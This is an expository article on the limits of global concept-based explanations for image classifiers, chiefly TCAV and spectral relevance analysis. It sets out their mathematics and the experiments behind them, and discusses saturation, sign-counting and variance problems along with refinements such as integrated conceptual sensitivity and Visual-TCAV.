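# Limits of Global Concept-Based Explanations: TCAV and Spectral Relevance Analysis

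## Local and global explanations of a classifier

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. A trained network contains millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it gave a particular photograph a particular label. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to explain these decisions. Its methods usually start from particular images, so someone who has studied explanations for two hundred photographs of zebras still wants to know what they imply about the next photograph.

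Two methods are meant to describe a whole class of images at once. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how often a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, would raise the network's score for a class. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the explanations of many single predictions to find groups of images that the network classifies on similar evidence. Researchers treat both methods as steps from "local" towards "global" explanation, though these terms should be used with some care.

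### Inside an example network

A neural network might sort photographs of animals into classes, one of which is "zebra". Each photograph enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for a given photograph is its activation. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. If the zebra logit is the highest, the network labels the photograph "zebra".

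The gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the pixels is a list with one entry per pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. If $h_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ on photograph $x$, the entry for the pixel at position $(a,b)$ is $\partial h_k(x)/\partial x_{a,b}$. The gradient can also be taken with respect to the activations in any intermediate layer, to show how the logit would respond to small changes in them. TCAV builds on this version.

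An attribution map gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Laid over the photograph in colour, it becomes a heatmap. Some maps come straight from the pixel gradient, often under the name "saliency map". Lapuschkin and colleagues use a different recipe, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output $f(x)$ and passes it backwards through the layers until every pixel $p$ has a share $R_p$. The shares satisfy

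$$\sum_p R_p = f(x),$$

so for a zebra logit of 8 the pixel scores add up to 8.

A gradient map measures how a small change to the image would affect the score, whereas an LRP map divides up the score that the network actually gave. The two maps can therefore disagree. If the zebra logit has levelled off, making the stripes slightly fainter would barely change it, so the gradient on the stripes is close to zero even though they were the main reason for the classification. *Best of both worlds* (2021) notes that this problem, called gradient saturation, also affects TCAV's measurement on each image.

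### How far a local explanation reaches

A local explanation explains why a model gave its output for one input. The standard example is a heatmap of one zebra photograph. Some definitions also cover nearby inputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation at an input $x^*$ as a simple model that closely matches the network on every input within a distance $r$ of $x^*$. This definition needs a value for $r$, which a raw gradient does not provide.

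Suppose an auditor knows only that a classifier belongs to some family of functions. Seeing its output at one point rules out every member of the family with a different output there, and seeing the explanation rules out every member with a different explanation. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call the explanation informative if it leaves a less complex family than the output alone did, where complexity is roughly the family's capacity to fit random labels. By this definition, the gradient at a point is not informative for the family of all differentiable functions. Intuitively, this is because a smooth function can have a given value and slope at one point and take almost any shape elsewhere.

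Gradients do become informative if the auditor also knows that the function has gentle slopes and little curvature, or is assured that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. The proofs concern tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave image classifiers to future work, so the result does not establish how informative a zebra heatmap is. It does show that an auditor needs extra evidence about how the function behaves away from the explained point.

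### Why researchers wanted more than single heatmaps

Even if every heatmap is sound, a large number of them is hard to use. Kim and colleagues imagine saliency maps for two cat photographs, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. Neither map shows how important ears are to the class "cat" overall, so a person has to look through the pictures one at a time and form an impression. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this process laborious and costly, and say that it does not scale well. Their main example uses PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 images, and many later collections are far larger.

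A local method may also produce contradictory explanations for two inputs of the same class, and Kim and colleagues expect users to lose trust when it does. But the disagreement is not necessarily a fault in the method. A linear model gives each feature the same weight for every input, while in a nonlinear model the important features can change from one input to the next, so the heatmaps can change too. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' example of ships, the wheelhouse is the best indicator of the class in one photograph, and the sails or the bow in another. Averaging the heatmaps does not help much. The average for ships simply highlights the centre of the image, presumably because that is where photographers put ships.

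So researchers wanted something between the single map and the crude average. *L2GTX* (2026), which deals with time-series classifiers, states that local explanations alone do not capture how patterns recur across a dataset or a class. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin research institute where Lapuschkin and some of his co-authors developed SpRAy, says that global methods measure only the features or effects an investigator already expects, so they are poor at finding unexpected ones. The institute presents SpRAy as a bridge between local and global methods because it automates the reading of large sets of local explanations.

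Collecting thousands of saliency maps and analysing them automatically cannot correct maps that reflect the picture more than the network. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with randomised weights gave saliency maps similar to those of the trained network.

### Three meanings of "global"

A global explanation is an account of how a model behaves over a class of inputs or over all inputs. That definition leaves room for three quite different claims:

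1. a class summary, which describes a set of examples of one class;
2. a class-wide claim, which is meant to hold for every input of the class;
3. a whole-model account, which covers the network's behaviour across all its classes.

A TCAV score is a summary of a class. If a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra logit in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. The other ten photographs do not contradict this summary, because the score already accounts for them. *Best of both worlds* explains that the measurement on each photograph can serve as a local explanation, and that aggregating the measurements gives the global score. Kim and colleagues write the score as a fraction of "all inputs with that given label", but in practice it is calculated only over the photographs that someone has collected.

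The original TCAV paper is not quite consistent about how much of a class a global explanation must cover. It describes a globally consistent explanation as one that is "true for most data points in a class", but shortly afterwards it criticizes local explanations because they do not hold "for all inputs in the class". A single zebra whose logit falls as stripes increase would refute a claim about all zebras, but not a claim about most of them.

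*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example of the strict reading. A global necessary reason for a class is a set of feature values without which the classifier assigns a different class. If stripes were a global necessary reason for "zebra", no input without stripes could receive that label. Establishing this would take a proof about the function or a check of every possible input, and a thousand agreeing photographs would not be enough. There are too many possible photographs to check them all.

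Explaining a whole model requires more than explaining one class. An explanation of the zebra logit that held for every zebra would still not show how the network handles horses or a photograph of a striped sofa. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, reserve the word "global" for explanations of the entire model and call explanations of a class or concept "semi-local". The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook call for holistic explanation, which is similarly broad.

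A claim about the whole model can still be a matter of degree. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a small set $K$ of features that largely fixes a classifier's decisions. Draw an input $x$ at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, then draw a second input $z$ that agrees with $x$ on the features in $K$ and is otherwise random. The quality of $K$ is the probability that the classifier $f$ gives both the same label:

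$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid z_K = x_K)}\,[f(x) = f(z)].$$

Their example is a model that approves loans. Income alone may determine the decision for one applicant but score poorly overall, because the model's decisions depend on the combination of income and debt. Income and the debt-to-income ratio together can score much higher, because they sort applicants into groups with consistent decisions. The local measure holds $x$ fixed at one applicant, and the global measure averages the local one over $\mathcal{D}$.

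The explanation then depends on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the cases in a dataset, it covers a negligible part of a high-dimensional input space. Koriche and Bounia warn that an explanation fitted to such a sparse sample may miss the model's true logic, particularly interactions between features that appear only when much more of the space is observed. Their own algorithm avoids this by querying the classifier on newly generated inputs, assuming that the features are discrete and vary independently. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph do not vary independently, so this solution does not transfer directly to the zebra network. Their warning still applies to it, because a photograph has far more dimensions than a loan application.

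Soon after TCAV was introduced, there were doubts about whether it should be classed as global. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Tjoa and Guan, 2019), a review focused on medicine, remarked that TCAV is global only "within each label" and does not cover the whole dataset at once. It added that perturbation, the small change on which the method relies, is local by definition. Both observations are correct, but the first concerns how many classes the score covers, and the second concerns how far from each example the measurement extends.

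Later taxonomies still disagree on how to classify these methods. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) classifies TCAV as global, which it defines as covering behaviour across the entire dataset. Wan and colleagues classify TCAV as semi-local and SpRAy as local, although elsewhere in the same survey they say SpRAy's clusters give a higher-level view of behaviour across samples. For someone using the result, the category matters less than the set of inputs the result is based on. A TCAV score for zebras and a SpRAy analysis of the zebra photographs both summarise a class.

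### Shortcuts, deployment and high stakes

A class summary may be a poor guide to a new photograph that differs from the previous ones, and shortcuts are one reason. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but not in general. It is also called a "spurious correlation" or a "Clever Hans strategy", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found an example in PASCAL VOC, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag and one classifier had learned to use the tag as evidence of a horse. The classifier had excellent test accuracy, but Lapuschkin and colleagues expect it to fail on horse photographs without the tag.

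A model's deployment distribution consists of the inputs it will receive in use and their frequencies. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* defines a global explanation relative to a region of inputs, such as the region on which people intend to use the network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of XAI for analysing tissue images, uses a looser definition, in which global explanations characterise behaviour "across a cohort or population". A cohort from one hospital may differ considerably from the population that the model will later serve. According to the same review, gradient-based heatmaps are sensitive to the scanner, the stain and the institution, so the explanations may change when the images do.

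How much this matters depends on the use. A use is high-stakes when a wrong output can seriously harm a person. Günther and colleagues mention decisions about loans, graduate admissions and job interviews; Innani and colleagues count diagnostic support and the prediction of treatment response among the high-risk tasks in pathology. Wan and colleagues say that in such settings it may be necessary to explain the model's complete decision logic, independently of any category. A TCAV score or a set of SpRAy clusters summarises past images, so a hospital needs a further argument to apply that summary to its next patient.

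## How TCAV scores a concept for a class

Kim and colleagues let the user define a concept such as "stripes" with pictures, because a trained network has no unit labelled with that concept. TCAV turns the pictures into a direction in the activations of one layer. It then counts the zebra photographs whose zebra logit would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

### From pictures to a direction

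The user supplies a concept set, such as pictures of striped objects, and a random set of unrelated photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of the network's classes. The sets can be small. For one of their tests, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The user also picks a layer, because TCAV works on one layer at a time and its scores can differ between layers.

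Each picture $x$ then goes through the network up to layer $l$, which produces the activation $f_l(x)$, a list of $m$ numbers that defines a point in $m$-dimensional space. A linear classifier fitted to these points finds a flat boundary that separates the striped pictures from the random ones as well as possible. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the striped side.

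Related concepts tend to produce similar CAVs. In the paper's example, a CAV for brown hair or black hair will partly be a CAV for hair. Kim and colleagues therefore also use relative CAVs, which replace the random set with examples of related concepts. A relative CAV for stripes separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones, so it should capture what distinguishes stripes from other patterns. Many of the paper's results depend on relative CAVs.

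Fitting a classifier always yields a CAV, even if both sets of pictures are random, so the CAV needs checking. One check ranks new pictures by how closely their activations align with the CAV. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which may reflect the suits in the CEO pictures. Another check adjusts a random image until it activates the CAV strongly; for a CAV of knitted texture, the result looked knitted. A third check is the linear classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures, which was high for colours throughout the network but rose in the later layers for objects and people. These checks all concern what the CAV represents. TCAV needs a second step because a network can represent a concept clearly without using it.

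### From a direction to a score

The layers after $l$ turn an activation into the logit of class $k$. Call that function $h_{l,k}$. Move the activation of one zebra photograph a short distance $\epsilon$ along the CAV, and divide the resulting change in the logit by $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the ratio approaches the directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

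$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l .$$

A computer calculates $S$ from the right-hand side, where the dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adds the results. Suppose the layer had only two numbers and the CAV were $(0.6, 0.8)$. A photograph with gradient $(2,-1)$ would have $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so a step towards stripes would raise its zebra logit. For a photograph with gradient $(1,-1)$, $S$ would be $-0.2$. The CAV is the same in both cases, but the gradient depends on the photograph because the network is not linear.

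With $X_k$ as the class set, the TCAV score is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

The two photographs above would give a score of 0.5. Kim and colleagues note that the score depends only on the sign of $S$, and that one could use a measure that accounts for its size. *Best of both worlds* gives a reason to prefer the sign. The scale of $S$ depends on the network and the layer, so nobody knows in advance what counts as a large value.

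A single CAV also depends on the random images used to train it. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random sets, typically 500 times, and run a two-sided t-test on the scores. If the test rejects a mean of 0.5, they count the concept as significantly related to the class. They tighten the significance threshold with a Bonferroni correction, which divides it by the number of hypotheses (two in their case). Users normally see the average score over the runs, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains.

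In the original experiments, the test rejected the concept "dotted" for zebras at one layer of GoogleNet, an image classifier, even though the concept had a high score. But an average score only slightly above 0.5 can pass the test. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard error of about 0.0045, and an average of 0.52 passes comfortably. The published code also differs from the published description. *Best of both worlds* reports in a footnote, based on an inquiry to the developers, that the code compares the scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures rather than with the fixed value of 0.5.

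### The original evidence

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to GoogleNet and Inception V3, two widely used classifiers. Red scored highly for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Less welcome results included the high relevance of "female" to the class "apron" and scores for ping-pong balls that supported an earlier finding linking the class to a particular race. For dumbbells, "arms" scored higher than the other concepts, which agrees with earlier images generated from the network that showed a dumbbell with an arm holding it.

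The plausibility of these results is weak evidence for TCAV, since a method that returned whatever people expect would also look good. So Kim and colleagues built a test where they had some independent knowledge of the answer. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each picture. With no noise, a picture of a cab always carried the word "cab". With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level, so that a network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both.

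To find out whether each network had learned to use the picture or the caption, they tested it on pictures without captions. High accuracy implied that the network could classify by the picture and didn't need the caption. For cabs, the networks used the picture more than the caption at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became noisier, and so did the TCAV score for the picture concept.

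This is reasonable support for TCAV in a simple setting, though the ground truth is only approximate, as Kim and colleagues say. Removing the caption shows whether a network can classify images without it, but not how much the network relies on the caption relative to the picture when both are present. A network that had learned to use both could still do well on the test. The experiment also involved only four networks and three classes that look very different from one another.

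Kim and colleagues used the same networks to compare TCAV with saliency maps. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and tested the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each participant did six tasks about one network, covering three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence. Participants identified the more important concept correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The two kinds of map never both led participants to the right answer.

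The maps did poorly, at least for this question and these readers. This does not establish that people understand TCAV any better, because the participants rated only saliency maps. Kim and colleagues compared people's readings of the maps with TCAV's numbers, without testing how people read those numbers.

The medical case concerned diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The network graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). The concepts were the signs doctors look for when grading, such as microaneurysms or scars from laser treatment. For level 4, the scores were high for the relevant signs and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the scores sometimes diverged from doctors' heuristics. For example, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher level (HMA in the paper) had a relatively high score.

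The network also often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and HMA appears more frequently at level 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on HMA at level 1. The explanation fits the error and is worth following up, but nobody in the study reduced the network's sensitivity to HMA and checked whether the over-grading stopped, so the cause remains a hypothesis.

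TCAV does have a practical advantage in this case, because a hospital can run it on the grading network it already uses without changing the network. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) applied TCAV to the same task alongside concept bottleneck models, which first predict the medical signs and then derive the grade from them. For the bottleneck models, the researchers had to modify the grading networks and fine-tune them to predict six signs. Because training data were limited, they also trained a version for only the four most common signs.

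In an appendix, Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on adversarial examples, which are images altered to force a chosen output. They made a network classify a noise image and a subtly changed non-zebra photograph as zebras with at least 99% confidence. The pattern of TCAV scores differed from that of ordinary zebras. The researchers suggested that such a difference might one day help detect adversarial examples, but they did not claim to have built a defence.

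### What the sign leaves out

The caption experiment asked which of two concepts mattered more. A count of positive slopes is a strange tool for that purpose, as a very small example shows. Let $a$ be the strength of a concept in the activation, let the CAV point along $a$, and let the logit be

$$h(a)=\min(a,1).$$

The logit rises with the concept until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. Take a class set of four inputs:

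| Concept strength $a$ | Logit | Slope along the CAV | Fall in the logit if $a$ becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Two of the four slopes are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. But removing the concept lowers all four logits, and lowers them most for the two inputs that the score treats as unaffected. This is the gradient saturation described earlier for saliency maps. The published t-test treats 0.5 as no effect, so if every run found the same CAV, the concept would fail the test even though the logit in this example depends only on the concept.

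If the slope is 0.01 on every input, the score is 1.0, the highest possible. A slope of 100 on every input gives the same score. A user who ranks concepts by their scores would rank these two equally, even though the same small step changes the logit 10,000 times as much for one as for the other. The score is also discontinuous at a slope of zero, as *α-TCAV* (2026) notes, so an arbitrarily small shift in the slope can change whether an input is counted.

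The count can also hide a minority of inputs. Suppose 90 of 100 inputs have a slope of 0.1 and the other ten have a slope of −5. The score is 0.9, which looks like strong evidence that the concept supports the class, but the average slope is $(90\times 0.1-10\times 5)/100=-0.41$, which has the opposite sign. If the ten are photographs of patients with a rare condition, they may be the ones an auditor most needs to see, and the score does not identify them. Averaging the slopes would not always reveal them either, because a large enough positive majority could hide the same ten patients. Finding them reliably requires looking at the individual values of $S$, which TCAV computes before reducing them to a count.

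Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, a documentation page for an open-source library of explanation methods, offers users a choice between aggregating by sign and by magnitude. Aggregating by magnitude distinguishes the slope of 0.01 from the slope of 100, but it doesn't solve the problem of saturation, because the two flat inputs in the table would still contribute zero.

At the end of a network the score can lose contact with the class set altogether. In many image classifiers the last step before the logits is an affine map, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

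$$h_k(a)=w_k\cdot a+b_k .$$

Here $a$ is the whole activation. The gradient is $w_k$ for every input, so $S=w_k\cdot v_C$ for every photograph. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) states as a theorem that the score of any one CAV at such a layer is either 0 or 1, regardless of the class set. This applies to the average-pooling layer in ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three common families of image classifier. An average score of 0.7 at that layer would therefore mean that 70% of the CAVs had a positive dot product with $w_k$, not that 70% of the zebra photographs had a positive $S$.

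Aslam and colleagues use this result to save computation. They replace a pass through the network for every photograph with one dot product, and propose using its result to approximate the scores at the layers just before. They measure the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference between their TCAV scores, and find it mostly above 0.75 for up to four layers back. An agreement of 0.75 still allows an average difference of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large for anything beyond rough screening.

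### Integrated gradients as an answer to saturation

*Best of both worlds* replaces the slope at one point with the slopes along a whole path. It borrows the idea from integrated gradients, a method for making saliency maps. The calculation begins at a baseline activation $a'$, meant to represent the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the activation $a$ of the actual input. Along the way it adds up the slopes in the direction of the CAV. The result, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), is

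$$\mathrm{ICS}_C^k(a,a')=\big((a-a')\cdot v_C\big)\int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a'+t(a-a')\big)\cdot v_C\;dt .$$

In the example with $h(a)=\min(a,1)$, take 0 as the baseline. For the input with $a=2$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5 and ICS is $2\times 0.5=1$. The input with $a=1.5$ also gets 1, and the other two get 0.2 and 0.5. These values equal the falls in the last column of the table. The global score is their average, 0.675. Because the method averages ICS over the class set, whereas TCAV counts signs, a uniformly tiny slope gives a tiny score.

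In real networks, which have many dimensions, ICS equals the effect of removing the concept if the baseline differs from the input only along the CAV. With other baselines, the two can differ.

The paper tests the method on two artificial datasets. The simpler one contains noisy images of a red or green bar that is either horizontal or vertical. A small network trained to classify the bar's orientation made no errors on the test set. Changing the bar's colour altered the network's output by only 0.0011 on average, so colour is practically irrelevant to it. Linear classifiers could still identify the colour perfectly from each of its three layers. Ordinary TCAV rated colour as significant in two of those layers, while the ICS values for colour were close to zero. TCAV can therefore report a concept that the network encodes but does not use.

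For the other dataset, the researchers pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks onto scenes such as bedrooms. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A good method should give "backpack" a high score in the object network and a neutral one in the scene network. To test this, the researchers subtracted the highest score in the scene network from the score in the object network. For the sign-based score, the ideal difference is 0.5, which is a score of 1 minus a neutral 0.5. At the last layer of a ResNet50 network, the median difference for "backpack" was 0, with a 95% interval from 0 to 1, so the result could fall at either end of that range depending on which pictures were used to compute the CAV. With ICS, the median was 0.75 and the interval ran from 0.70 to 0.79.

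The improvement depends on the choice of baseline and layer, though. The figure of 0.75 comes from a baseline that subtracts 100 times the CAV from the activation. The difference for "backpack" fell to 0.18 with a baseline of zeros, and to 0.05 with a baseline chosen to make the network maximally undecided. According to the paper, subtracting a large enough multiple makes every direction look relevant, and the choice of multiple is left to future work. Some supposedly uninformative baselines were in fact informative. For example, the network for bars classified a plain white image as "vertical" with a probability of about 100%. In the earlier layers of the ResNet50 network, ICS often did no better than TCAV. At one of these layers, both methods had medians close to zero for "dog".

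On ordinary photographs the two methods can lead to different conclusions about bias. For the class "basketball" in an EfficientNet classifier, the sign-based score was 0.91 for perceived race and 0.85 for perceived gender, high enough to concern an auditor. The ICS values for both were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Many small slopes with the same sign would produce this combination, as in the example with a slope of 0.01. The researchers warn that their result does not prove the network unbiased. A poorly estimated direction can also make ICS small, and the CAV for race classified pictures with only about 75% accuracy, compared with about 99% for the concepts related to the game.

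*Best of both worlds* also reports a user study with 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Each saw 40 pictures and guessed whether a network's top prediction would be "zebra". Average accuracy was 69% for the group given no explanations, 65% for the group given global concept scores, and 82% for the group given both the global scores and the ICS values for each picture. Global explanations alone did not help, and may have slightly reduced accuracy.

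The third group's gain is large, but its cause is less clear. ICS is calculated from the network's output on the same picture, and high values go with a high zebra probability. Participants may therefore have inferred the answer from the size of the bars without learning much about how the network works. On the 11 pictures that the network misclassified, where an explanation would be most valuable, the third group scored 74% and the first group 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers caution that the task did not suit global explanations because it concerned single pictures, many of them borderline. That is fair, but one of the main reasons people want a global explanation is to predict the network's output on unfamiliar pictures.

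### Visual-TCAV: how much and where

Even a well-calibrated score for stripes does not show which part of the photograph produced it, so it cannot reveal whether the CAV also encodes savannah grass. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) adds a map of where in the picture the network detects the concept, and combines it with a measure of how much the concept contributes to the logit.

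The method applies to convolutional networks, whose layers consist of many small grids called feature maps. Each map responds to some pattern, and each position in it corresponds to a region of the picture. De Santis and colleagues calculate the CAV as the difference between the average activation of the concept set and that of the random set. They then average over positions, which leaves one weight $p_i$ for each feature map $F_i$. The concept map is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero:

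$$M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i p_i F_i\Big).$$

They rescale the concept map using the concept set and the random set, so that 1 corresponds to a typical strong response to the concept and 0 to a typical response to unrelated pictures. The map does not depend on any class, so they connect it to one by applying integrated gradients at the same layer, with a baseline of zeros, to get each activation's contribution to the class logit. The final attribution is a weighted sum of these contributions, with more weight on feature maps that respond to the concept and on positions where the concept map has high values. They average this attribution over a set of pictures, 200 in their experiments, to get a global score.

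In one case, a network labelled a photograph of an ox as a Dalmatian. The attribution for "spotted" made up more than half of the Dalmatian logit, and readers could check on the map where the network had found the spots. A TCAV score for the class "Dalmatian" could have suggested that spots matter in general, but it could not have explained this mistake.

To compare Visual-TCAV with TCAV, De Santis and colleagues adapted the experiment with zebras, cabs and cucumbers, replacing the captions with coloured tags ("Z" for zebras, "T" for taxis and "C" for cucumbers). They trained five networks, on data in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures carried tags, and tested them on pictures with the wrong tag. This is a better test than leaving the caption out, because the object and the tag point to different classes and accuracy reflects which one the network relies on more. As the share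 of tagged training pictures grew, accuracy fell. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks mistook for taxis because of the "T". The Visual-TCAV attributions for the cucumber and for the "T" followed this change. The TCAV scores were high for both objects and tags in all the networks trained with tags, so they could not show which mattered more.

The network trained entirely on tagged pictures had also learned an unintended rule. It labelled a picture "zebra" whenever it detected neither a "T" nor a "C", whether or not a "Z" was present. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" an attribution of almost zero. But working out the rule also required the accuracy tests, because a method that maps the presence of concepts cannot directly show the effect of an absence.

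The figures from two further tests are weaker evidence than they appear. In one, De Santis and colleagues asked GPT-5, a language model, to judge from explanations whether the object or the tag had mattered more. It was right for 98% of the Visual-TCAV explanations, compared with 72% for Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, and 66% for integrated gradients. However, the prompts for the other methods contained a single heatmap, while the Visual-TCAV prompts contained a separate map and a numerical attribution for each of the two candidates. Part of the difference must come from laying out the answer in this way.

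The other test removed each concept's direction step by step from the last layer of several networks, for 49 concept-class pairs. In a ResNet50V2 network, the average logit during the removal was 14.2 for the concepts that Visual-TCAV ranked first, and 18.4 and 18.9 for those ranked second and third. So the ranking predicts which direction matters most to the logit. But because the removal and the attribution use the same CAV, the test doesn't show whether that direction corresponds to the concept the user had in mind.

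The global figure measures something different from the TCAV score. For concepts that appear only in some pictures of a class, such as pews in churches, De Santis and colleagues average only over pictures that contain them, so the figure gives the concept's contribution when it is present, regardless of how often it appears. They also discard negative contributions. In the earlier example of 100 inputs, the ten with strongly negative slopes would add little or nothing to the average, so this figure would not reveal the minority either. Finding it would require examining the inputs one by one with a method that keeps negative values. The attributions of different concepts can also overlap and do not add up to the logit, so a user who has tested stripes, grass and horse shapes cannot calculate how much of the zebra logit remains unexplained. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their method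 cannot verify that a list of concepts is complete.

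## How concept and random examples change a TCAV score

The user labels a CAV "stripes", but its direction depends on the pictures the user collected. A larger random set makes the direction less variable, but it doesn't correct for other features the striped pictures share. If they all contain grass, for example, the CAV may be very stable and still represent the wrong concept.

### Chance variation between random sets

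*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* points out that running TCAV twice with different random sets may give a score of 0.7 the first time and 0.5 the second. The first score suggests that the concept supports the class, and the second suggests that it has no consistent effect. The paper proves that, for a fixed concept set, the variance of the CAV (the sum of the variances of its entries) falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. In its experiments, which used values of $N$ from 10 to 300 and 50 CAVs at each value, the variance fell at roughly this rate in models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text.

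The conceptual sensitivity $S$ of a single photograph stabilizes at the same rate, but in most of the experiments the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as the CAV became more stable.

The paper attributes this to "borderline points", which are inputs whose $S$ is at or near zero. Suppose the error in $S$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. If the true value of $S$ for a photograph is 0.05, $S$ will come out positive about 69% of the time with 100 random pictures and practically always with 10,000. If the true value is exactly zero, $S$ will come out positive half of the time with either number, and the smaller error with 10,000 doesn't help because the TCAV score uses only the sign of $S$.

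Sign changes in borderline photographs don't reliably cancel out, because the whole class set shares one CAV. Suppose 20 of 100 zebra photographs have directional derivatives close enough to zero that a new CAV could change their signs. If the signs flipped independently, the score's standard deviation would be about 0.02. If the photographs' gradients are nearly the same, all 20 signs flip together, and the standard deviation is about 0.1.

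When the score is averaged over $s$ independent runs, the variance of the average falls as $1/s$. The paper therefore recommends several runs with modest random sets for a stable score, and one large random set for a stable direction, for example to remove a bias from a network.

These results hold the concept set fixed, though, and a different set of striped pictures would also move the CAV. *α-TCAV* derives the combined variance for a CAV calculated as the difference between the average activations of the two sets. With $n$ concept pictures and $N$ random ones, it is

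$$\mathrm{Var}(v_C)=\frac{V_c}{n}+\frac{V_r}{N},$$

where $V_c$ and $V_r$ measure how widely the activations spread within each set. Concepts in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, have about 50 examples on average. If $n=50$ and the two spreads are equal, increasing $N$ from 50 to 5,000 only halves the total variance. Random pictures are cheap and concept pictures are not, so in practice the concept set is likely to be the bottleneck.

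### A smoother score

*α-TCAV* keeps the CAV but replaces the count of positive signs with a smooth score. It first divides $S(x)$ by $\tau(x)$, the standard deviation that $S(x)$ would have across CAVs from different samples of pictures, and then turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x\in X_k}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the score separates positive from negative values of $S$. With $\kappa=1$, a photograph whose $S$ is three standard deviations above zero contributes 0.999, and one a tenth of a standard deviation above zero contributes 0.54. If the errors are normal and the user has no prior opinion, these numbers are the probabilities that the true slope is positive. A very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary count.

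The method trains a single CAV on all the pictures, contrary to the advice to spread them over several runs. Splitting them makes each CAV noisier. Suppose the true slope for a photograph is positive and equal to the standard deviation of the slope estimated with a single CAV. The estimate is then positive 84% of the time. Spreading the pictures over four runs doubles the standard deviation, so each run gives a positive estimate only 69% of the time. Averaging the runs gives a more stable score, but one closer to 0.5.

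If $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the smooth score has the same expected value as the average over $s$ runs, and its variance is no larger. For a neutral concept, the variance is about a third smaller. These results assume normal errors with a known covariance, but users have to estimate the covariance. Averaging over runs is still good advice for someone who keeps the ordinary count.

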